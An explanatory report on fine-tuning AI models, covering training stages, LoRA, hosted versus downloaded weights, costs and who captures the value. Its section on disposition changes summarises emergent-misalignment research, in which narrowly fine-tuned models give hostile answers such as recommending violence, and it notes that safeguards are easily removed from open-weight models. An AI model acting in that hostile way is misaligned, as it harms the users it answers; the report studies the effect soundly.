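# Cheap fine-tuning of AI models: effects on market concentration, safety responsibility and liability

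## How a model is made in stages, and who does each stage

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model. A hospital group might train a general language model on a few thousand of its own discharge letters, until the model drafts letters in the hospital's format. The organisation that built the original model, the base developer, may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while the organisation that modifies it, the fine-tuner, may spend very little. That gap raises questions about who earns the money, whether a few base developers end up supplying everyone, who can keep the modified models safe, and who is legally liable when one of them causes harm. The answers depend a good deal on who does which part of the work.

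### The stages of training

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each small processing unit in a neural network affects the next, and training adjusts them to improve the network's output. Anyone with the file and the necessary hardware can run the model and train it further.

The first and most general stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next one. Most of a model's knowledge and ability comes from this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

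A raw pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may carry on with more questions. Post-training, the second stage, turns it into something people can use. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that Evon, a model for Indian languages, was fluent after pretraining, and that further training on examples taught it to follow a request, call tools, keep up a conversation and answer in the language the user wanted. Many researchers reserve the term "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained. Here it means any model that others build on, including finished assistants.

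The non-profit Allen Institute for AI published every stage of making its Olmo 3 family of models, which is rare. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model, with 32 billion weights, was first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. It then went through a shorter stage on material rich in mathematics, code and instructions, and another on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips, and post-training took about nine more. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the 56 days come to $2.75 million.

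That sum is small compared with the cost of a leading system. Olmo 3 is a mid-sized model, and the figure leaves out the research that produced the recipe. A single pass of post-training takes less work than the nine days suggest, because the team trained at four different settings side by side to find the best one and lost time to unstable hardware. But post-training has no fixed end point. After the first release, the institute ran one more training stage for another 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost roughly $226,000 at the same price, and produced a better model.

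Developers were still following this order in 2026. The chip company AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same sequence, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Developers choose how to divide their effort between the stages, but limited resources sometimes constrain that choice. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) presents its model as a preliminary release because pretraining had used up most of the time on the cluster.

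Post-training affects what a model can do as well as how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used. In the Interconnects article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, argues that post-training mostly draws out and strengthens behaviour that pretraining has already made possible. If Lambert is right, a fine-tuner can get a great deal from a small amount of training, but only with a good base model.

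### Ways of changing the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects example requests, each with a good answer, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that answer, token by token. Preference tuning, a related method, uses pairs of answers to the same request and pushes the model towards the better one.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but no worked examples. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the score can be as simple as whether the final number is right. The method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one, but each attempt provides little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, estimates that an attempt marked right or wrong provides roughly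 one bit, whereas a worked example provides something to learn from at every token. When an attempt is thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning provides about a thousand times less information per token than worked examples do.

Either kind of training can update every weight in the model, which is called full fine-tuning. This usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model. According to MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), it is often too expensive to be practical, because many current models have tens of billions of weights.

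The common way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. For each original matrix *W*, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and uses

*W′ = W + γBA*

where *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, their product is as large as *W*, so the two can be added together. But the trainer only has to find 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The 16 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank leaves room for a more complicated change.

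In Thinking Machines' experiments on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. For reinforcement learning, an adapter of rank 1 was enough. This is plausible because reinforcement learning gives the adapter little information to store. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yields about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights holds 3 million numbers. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since its own service uses LoRA, but it also reports where the method fails. Those limits make LoRA poorly suited to pretraining, though it works well for adjusting an existing model.

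Adapters also affect the cost of running modified models. They leave the original weights unchanged, so one server can hold a single copy of the base model and many customers' adapters at once.

In this report, writing a better prompt does not count as fine-tuning because it does not change the model's weights. The literature defines the term more broadly. For example, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts prompting and document search as fine-tuning, so its conclusions also cover businesses that do not change a model's weights.

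### The chain from developer to user

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the full supply chain, from the firms that sell computing power and training data to the person typing a question. Five roles matter most here. Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026, illustrates them.

| Role | What the party does | Composer 2 |
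|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Trains and supplies the base model | Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, with Kimi K2.5 |
| Fine-tuner | Trains the base model further | Cursor |
| Hosting company | Runs the machines for training or use | Fireworks AI |
| Deploying business | Puts the model into a product | Cursor |
| User | Works with the product | Programmers |

Moonshot confirmed the arrangement in a public statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), and called it an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor had not mentioned Kimi at launch. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. So customers may not know who trained the original model behind a product, which matters when something goes wrong.

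Fine-tuning can be expensive. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, which would mean that Cursor used about three times as much computing as went into the base. Cursor was trying to make the model better at programming. Behavioural fine-tuning, which changes a model's tone, its role or what it refuses more than what it can do, is a much smaller job, and the claim that fine-tuning is cheap applies mainly to this kind.

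Nobody has a good count of fine-tuners. Williams and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that there were thousands, but their category also includes firms that build software around a model without changing its weights. They noted that Hugging Face, the main public library of models, then held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

One firm often fills several roles. Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026, with weights that anyone can download, and lets customers fine-tune it on its Tinker service. That makes the company both a base developer and a host. It is also a customer of sorts, because it used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In a passage that Willison quotes, the company recommends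 Inkling as a good base for customisation. It does not claim that Inkling is the strongest model available. This is an unusual way to present a new model, and it suggests that the company expects to earn its money from customisation.

### Hosted fine-tuning and downloaded weights

There are two main ways to fine-tune somebody else's model, and they leave the base developer with very different powers.

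In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples, the host trains the model on its own machines, and the customer then sends requests to the tuned model over the internet. The host can step in at each point. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft automatically scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set level. After training, it tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft does not let customers download the models they tune this way.

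The host can also switch the model off. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. That date is 23 October 2026 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. A business that has built a product on a hosted model therefore depends on the host's decision to keep it running. Tessl, a software vendor, pointed out in 2026 that Google still offered hosted fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude.

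Whoever runs the servers has these powers, and that may not be the base developer. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models entirely on its own machines and does not pass customers' logs to the firms that supply the models. A base developer that licenses its weights to a cloud company this way may be unable to see what a given customer does with them, even though they stay secret from the public.

Anyone can download an open-weight model. The fine-tuner can then train it on its own hardware, keep its data in-house, and continue for as long as it likes, whatever the base developer decides. The base developer cannot recall the weights or make users install a corrected version. A site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that safeguards, the measures a developer takes to stop a model from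 causing harm, are much easier to remove from an open-weight model. Open-weight models can still come with conditions. Meta, for instance, attaches a restrictive licence to its Llama models, but a licence does little against a fine-tuner whom the base developer never hears about.

Many cases fall in between. The Decoder reported that Tinker began by offering customers open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba, which Thinking Machines fine-tunes on its own computers. Thinking Machines had no part in making these models, but it can inspect the training and stop it, while Meta and Alibaba cannot. The arrangement for Composer 2 is the same, with Fireworks as the host. However, a fine-tuner that dislikes a host's rules can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

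### The argument in outline

Put together, these facts suggest an argument about where cheap fine-tuning leads:

1. Changing how a finished model behaves is cheap.
2. Pretraining a model that is worth changing remains expensive.
3. Base models and fine-tuning are complements, like printers and ink, so that when one gets cheaper people want more of the other.
4. Therefore, as fine-tuning spreads, income, safety duties and legal exposure move between base developers, fine-tuners and the companies that host and deploy their models.

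Any of these three premises could be false. Composer 2 shows that the first fails for some kinds of fine-tuning. The second depends on how good the model has to be, since the Allen Institute trained a respectable one for under $3 million in computing. The third concerns demand and does not determine which side gets the extra money.

The conclusion has three parts, and one could be right even if another is wrong. Income depends on all three premises and on how many base developers are competing. Safety duties depend on behaviour being easy to change and on who holds the weights when someone changes it, and have little to do with complements. Legislators and courts decide who bears legal exposure, and they may choose a party that has no practical means of preventing the harm. The sections below test each premise and then each part of the conclusion, starting with how much a few thousand examples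 can change a model.

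## What a few thousand examples can and cannot change

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters may want to change the model's disposition, such as its tone, its preferred layout or how readily it refuses requests. It may also want to improve a skill, such as catching drug interactions, or add knowledge, such as the names and rules of its wards. A few thousand examples change disposition easily, sometimes more than the fine-tuner intended. They improve a skill when the base model already has most of it, but they are a poor way to add knowledge.

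### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that a small set of examples is enough comes largely from an experiment at Meta. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a raw pretrained Llama model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They picked 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, took 50 from an existing dataset and wrote 200 themselves. They used no reinforcement learning or preference tuning.

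Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new requests with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model that the team had trained on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

This led the team to propose the "superficial alignment hypothesis", where "alignment" means turning a raw model into an assistant. The hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style to use with people. If that were right, fine-tuning would take little work whatever the fine-tuner wanted to change.

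The crowd workers, however, judged whole answers, and a well-presented answer can be wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of a set of test problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when they asked GPT-4o which copy gave the better replies to those same problems, it chose the LIMA copy 84% of the time. They used a machine judge instead of crowd workers, but LIMA's team had found that human and machine judges mostly agreed.

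Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples, up to 10,000, for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. In mathematics and the multi-step questions, where they sorted the errors by type, mistakes of format levelled off after about 100 examples. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power law:

*P ∝ D^(1/b)*

where *P* is accuracy, *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 5, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.15, and the next gain of that size would need another doubling. The law can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy stops at 100%. Within the range they tested, the curves for different base models did not cross, so a model that started ahead stayed ahead.

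Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal, but rejects the word "superficial" because it suggests that drawing out what a model learned in pretraining is a minor, cosmetic step. He thinks such small sets improve scores on chat evaluations, but that the improvement often fails to carry over to harder tasks. He says this is why Meta would not train its own chat models on the LIMA data alone, and puts the industry norm for this kind of training at roughly a million prompts.

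### Measuring the size of the change

Part of this dispute comes from loose words, since nobody had defined "knowledge", "ability" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. If the program may also use a trained model, the definition becomes

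*C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }*

where *T* is the task, *δ* the target score, *θ* the model's weights and *P* the program. The weights do not count towards the length.

A program that solves 90% of a set of school mathematics problems without using a model would presumably be very long, because it would need to handle English, plan the steps and do the sums. If the program can use a good model, it only has to supply what the model lacks, which might be a prompt, an adapter, or a set of examples to train the model on before it answers. The hypothesis is that for many difficult tasks, the shortest program that solves the task is short when it has access to a pretrained model.

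No method can find the shortest program for certain, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the best score at each length, which gives upper limits on the true complexity. On GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems, their raw pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph of text) raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and longer ones added little. A smaller model, SmolLM3, reached its best score only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes.

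These results are compatible with both views. Most of the improvement can come from a tiny amount of information, while the last few points may need a million times more. The paper therefore responds to Raghavendra and Lambert that any claim that adaptation is easy must specify a target score. This response is fair, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because the paper does not set how short a program or how high a score would count as evidence.

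Once a base developer had post-trained Olmo 3 or SmolLM3, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little further difference on mathematics or instruction following. Both developers had included training data for those two tests, which probably explains some of the effect. Even so, a fine-tuner who starts from a finished assistant may find that the developer has already made the easy gains on common tasks.

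The measure also covers only the finished program, not the work of finding it. A very small change can still take a lot of computing to discover.

### Improving a skill

In an extreme case from reinforcement learning, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics using an adapter with only 13 trainable numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so the adapter achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training. Training the adapter took three passes over 8,523 problems with eight attempts at each problem per pass, or roughly 205,000 attempts.

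The paper reports a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, but one of its tables, using a baseline from earlier work, gives the untrained model 88.2%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison between training methods does not depend on that baseline. When only 13 parameters were trained, supervised fine-tuning reached 83% on GSM8K, against 91% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that learning from worked examples forces the adapter to store their wording as well as their method, whereas reinforcement learning rewards only what leads to a right answer.

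If 26 bytes can produce such a gain, most of the skill must already have been in the model. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes this as a prominent view of reinforcement learning. The evidence is that the original model, given many attempts at each problem, often solves as many problems as the tuned one, so training has made good solutions more frequent without making new ones possible.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compared models that differed in how often they already produced a target behaviour. When training rewarded only complete success, the models that almost never produced the behaviour failed to learn it, because there was almost nothing to reward.

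Fine-tuning can sometimes add ability, but the training problems must be matched to the particular model's level. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counted a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was right, so a model would gain little by merely giving right answers more often. Reinforcement learning improved this score when pretraining had covered the task only thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do.

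Small supervised sets can also improve a skill if they teach the right habit. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) examined LIMO, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 817 mathematics problems with long solutions that include self-checks. LIMO also got better at reasoning outside mathematics, probably because it had started to write longer answers in every subject. Training on ordinary short solutions generalised poorly and often made models worse at other kinds of reasoning.

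The hospital's result depends on the base model. If the model can sometimes detect a drug interaction, training may make it do so regularly. If it never does, a few thousand examples are unlikely to be enough. A firm that wants a large improvement has to train much more heavily, as Cursor did with Composer 2.

### Adding knowledge

Fine-tuning can add new facts to a model, but this can make the model less accurate. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than material consistent with their existing knowledge. As they learned the unfamiliar facts, they gave more false answers to other questions, in proportion to the number of new facts learned.

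In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it could already state and 8,000 it could not. The model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on a separate set of familiar facts fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left out the new facts, accuracy on the separate set held steady.

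The cause seems to be interference between similar names. After learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million new facts about random strings of characters did almost no harm. Fine-tuners who know to look for the damage can largely avoid it with self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting away from its own earlier outputs. When Kaplan and colleagues tested this method, it cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

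A model may also learn a fact but fail to produce it when the request is worded differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught models the capitals of fictional countries in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". One model completed such sentences correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the right answer when the request was written as a list entry, "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training did not help. A second model, which had first been trained on several forms of request using unrelated facts, got 97.7% of the list entries right.

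These models were very small, with at most 1.5 billion weights. A finished assistant has been trained on questions in many forms, so it would probably fail much less often. But the weakness has appeared elsewhere too. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 80% on questions that resembled the training data, but 0% on questions about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. Many of a hospital's wards, staff and local procedures have such names.

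Putting the relevant document in the prompt usually works better than fine-tuning on it. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the two on 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. The questions required combining an event with another fact, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed singer. A model first trained in multi-step reasoning answered 55% of these correctly after fine-tuning on the events, and 71% when the prompt contained the event instead. The comparison slightly favors prompting, because the researchers always supplied the right event, whereas a real search system sometimes picks the wrong document. Still, the hospital would do better to look up its ward rules as needed and use fine-tuning only for the format of the letters.

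### Changing a disposition, and changing too much

Small datasets have their largest effects on a model's disposition, and these effects can extend well beyond the subject of the examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, for instance recommending violence to a user with marital problems. The original model gave no such answers. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned the same way, the rate was about 50%.

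Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. To find the cause, they trained other copies on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither produced similar behaviour. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the intent that the examples implied apparently made the difference. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose because they showed the effect well. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

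The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which persona the model imitates. Pretraining data contain the words of all sorts of people, real and fictional, and a model must be able to imitate them to predict that text well. Training on examples of subtly harmful help may make the model more likely to imitate a malicious character, even when it answers unrelated questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns that had grown stronger, including one they named the toxic persona. Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the tuned models reduced them. After the insecure-code training, fine-tuning on just 200 benign examples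 removed the misalignment completely.

If the explanation is right, the persona should exist before any bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. Nadaf ran the same replies through the untouched model twice, once with an introduction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, the difference in the numbers had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences lay mostly along a few directions (a subspace), and much the same directions appeared in four unrelated fields.

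Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while continuously removing this subspace from the model's internal activity. This reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%, so the effect was specific to the persona directions.

This is strong evidence for the persona account, though only in one model. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the method is not yet a practical fix. A fine-tuner wants to keep the narrow lesson and lose the side effect, and Nadaf could not separate them. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit it out of the weights failed.

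It is less clear how often ordinary fine-tuners will run into the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open-weight models. Only two showed the effect consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The models learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem and kept, on average, 93% of what they had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about early stopping from experiments on a 32-billion-weight model. Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models, which favours their conclusion, but the right moment to stop varied widely between models, so a fine-tuner would have to test for it.

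Their finding about size does not apply to every kind of data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with between 7 and 27 billion weights on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. All four became misaligned, at rates between 17% and 35%. Training on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, even though the documents strongly activated the same personas. Nearly all the datasets that produce emergent misalignment have been machine-written question-and-answer pairs, so a hospital that trains on its own doctors' letters is probably at low risk. A firm that generates its training data with another model has more reason to check for misalignment.

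### What the training run costs

Fine-tuning a model three times on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 15 million training tokens. Moonshot reports that it pretrained Kimi K2, an earlier model in the family behind Composer 2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, about a million times as many.

The same ratio holds for computing. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, and training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Multiplying the active weights by six and by the number of tokens gives the operations in the table below. The last two rows assume that a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour, the price the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3.

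| | Fine-tuning run | Pretraining Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 million | 15.5 trillion |
| Operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 2 | 2.1 million |
| Rental cost | $4 | $4.1 million |

The ratio is more reliable than the dollar amounts, which are both too low. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights in total, far too many for one chip, so fine-tuning it would take many chips at once and use them less efficiently. A hosting company's price also has to cover staff, idle machines and profit. The pretraining figure leaves out failed runs, experiments, data and salaries. Even at a hundred times the estimate, the fine-tuning run would cost $400.

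Reinforcement learning costs more per example because the model has to generate attempts to be scored, but it can still be cheap on a small model. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) spent $9 training and evaluating their best reasoning model, which had 1.5 billion weights and solved 43% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition.

### What stays expensive

With computing this cheap, most of the cost of behavioural fine-tuning is people's time, much of it spent on the data. Zhou and colleagues found it laborious to write varied examples in a consistent style, but their tests suggest that the effort was worthwhile. On a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality raised the average rating of the answers by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind did little. In a specialised field, the writers also have to be experts. A lawyer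 or doctor who spends 15 minutes on each of 5,000 examples will need 1,250 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $125,000. The computing would cost very little by comparison.

Fine-tuners can save money by having another model write the examples or by using records they already own, but both kinds of data need checking. Machine-written examples can pass an unwanted disposition to the fine-tuned model. An organisation's records may be full of facts that are new to the base model, and training on that kind of material made other answers worse in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

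Testing is the other large cost, and it grows with what the fine-tuner has to rule out. A hospital can check fairly quickly whether its letters have the right layout. Checking that the model has not become worse at something else, or lost some of the base developer's safeguards, is much harder. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared 104 tuned models using the standard eight-question test for emergent misalignment. The score was a good guide to how much a model had changed overall but a poor guide to what had changed, so a fine-tuner can learn from a cheap test that something has gone wrong without learning what. When two models had identical scores, the largest gap between them on any single behaviour was typically 0.28, four times the study's measurement floor.

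Some tests also need access that a customer may not have. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open-weight models during training and examined each one to find the right moment to stop. They could not do this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI tunes on its own machines, so they trained it more gently instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

Finally, developers have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever they change base models, because an adapter fitted to one model's weights is useless on another. Customers of a hosted service have to switch when the host retires their base model. A developer with downloaded weights can keep using the same model, but if better base models remain better after tuning, as Raghavendra and colleagues found, competitors that switch to them will overtake it.

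When a fine-tuner switches to a new model, repeating the training run costs little, but repeating the tests costs as much as before. Examples that set a tone or layout will usually carry over. Problems chosen to be just beyond the old model's ability may be too easy for the new one to learn anything from, in which case the fine-tuner will have to find harder ones.

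## Who earns more when fine-tuning becomes cheap

When the computing or labor for a fine-tuning job costs less, the saving may go to the base developer as higher fees, to the fine-tuner as higher profit, or to customers as lower prices. Most of it goes to whoever supplies something that competitors can't.

### Cheap complements

Base models and fine-tuning are complements, so when one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky gives the example of flights to Miami and hotel rooms there in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). Cheaper flights bring more visitors, which increases demand for hotel rooms.

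Spolsky concluded that a company should want its complements to be as cheap as possible, which happens when many competitors sell indistinguishable versions of them. Microsoft licensed an operating system to IBM non-exclusively for its personal computer, so it could also sell it to firms that cloned the machine. Competition between those firms pushed down the price of computers, people bought more of them, and Microsoft sold more software. Fine-tuning complements a base model, so by the same reasoning a base developer should want it to be cheap. Xu and colleagues treat the cost of fine-tuning as partly the base developer's choice, because in their model a more open base model is cheaper to fine-tune.

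Higher demand does not guarantee higher profit, though. If flights to Miami get cheaper and the city has few hotels, room rates go up, but if anyone could open a hotel overnight, rates would stay close to cost and travellers would keep the saving.

### A product worth 100

Suppose a customer would pay up to 100 for a tuned product, and tuning costs 30. This example leaves out the cost of running the model and the cost of pretraining, which the base developer has already paid. The base model and the tuning together create 70 of value for someone to keep, or 100 if tuning becomes free.

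In strategy+business' *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, the economists Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff offer a rule for dividing the value that firms create together. A firm's added value is the total value created with the firm, minus the total that everyone else could create without it. If nothing restricts competition, no firm gets more than its added value. For example, a laptop is useless without the glass in its screen, but several companies make that glass. Computer makers would hardly miss any one of them, so each one's added value is a few pennies per machine. Brandenburger and Stuart, in *Value-Based Business Strategy*, show that under certain conditions added value is the most a firm can get, though it may get less.

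The table applies the rule to four markets.

| Who supplies what | Who keeps the value | Tuning costs 30 | Tuning is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base model, many equal fine-tuners | Base developer | 70 | 100 |
| Several equal base models, one fine-tuner with unique data | Fine-tuner | 70 | 100 |
| Several equal base models, many equal fine-tuners | Customer | 70 | 100 |
| One base model, one possible fine-tuner | The two firms, by bargaining | 70 | 100 |

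When there is one base model and many equal fine-tuners, the fine-tuners compete for access to the model. If each can sell its product for 100 and spends 30 on tuning, the base developer can charge up to 70 for access. Once tuning is free, it can charge up to 100. The fine-tuners make no profit in either case, and the base developer collects the whole saving.

If several base models are equally good but only one fine-tuner has the right data, the base developers undercut each other until the fee is close to the cost of supplying another copy, which is zero here. The fine-tuner's gain rises from 70 to 100. The base developers earn nothing towards the cost of pretraining, so some might not stay in business for long.

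When both sides face plenty of competition, the price of the product falls from 30 to 0 and the customer gets all the value. With only one firm on each side, neither can make the product without the other. Each has an added value of 70, but they cannot both receive it, so the rule does not determine how they divide the money.

In practice, most advantages are partial. Suppose there is one base model, and one fine-tuner's data makes its product worth 100, while its rivals' products are worth 80. If tuning costs 30, the value left after that cost is 70 with this fine-tuner and 50 without it, so it can earn at most 20. If tuning becomes free, those values rise to 100 and 80, and the most it can earn is still 20. Its rivals' costs have fallen as much as its own, and the saving goes to the base developer. A fine-tuner whose only advantage is efficiency does worse. If it can tune for 30 and its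 rivals need 50, it can also earn up to 20, but it loses that once tuning is free for everyone.

Competition from a weaker base model limits the base developer in the same way. Suppose many fine-tuners can turn a closed model into a product worth 100, or a free open-weight model into one worth 60. When tuning costs 30, customers can buy the open-weight version for 30 and come out 30 ahead. The closed model's developer must leave them at least as well off, so it can charge at most 40 for the model. When tuning is free, customers come out 60 ahead with the open-weight version and the developer can still charge at most 40, so the entire saving of 30 goes to customers. Good open-weight models exist, as Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 shows, so this case is probably more realistic for most products than a market with only one usable base model.

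### More customers, and different prices

The single-customer example leaves out the growth in demand that makes complements attractive. Suppose instead that there are 100 potential customers, whose valuations range evenly from 0 to 100, and that one base developer charges many competing fine-tuners the same fee per sale. When tuning costs 30 per sale, the most profitable fee is 35. The product sells for 65, 35 customers buy it, and the developer earns 1,225. When tuning is free, the most profitable fee is 50, 50 customers buy the product, and the developer earns 2,500.

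So the base developer's income doubles, partly from a higher fee and partly from customers who previously found the product too expensive. Customers also gain, because the price drops from 65 to 50. They get about a third of the total gain even though the base developer has no competitors, because a developer that sets a single fee cannot collect the most each customer would pay.

A developer can earn more by pricing more flexibly. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) found that a sole seller of models that customers can fine-tune does best with a menu of two-part tariffs. Each tariff combines a fixed charge with a usage charge, and heavier users face higher markups. Their 2026 revision, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, adds competition between a leading closed model and a group of open-source models, which changes who buys and how much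 computing each customer uses.

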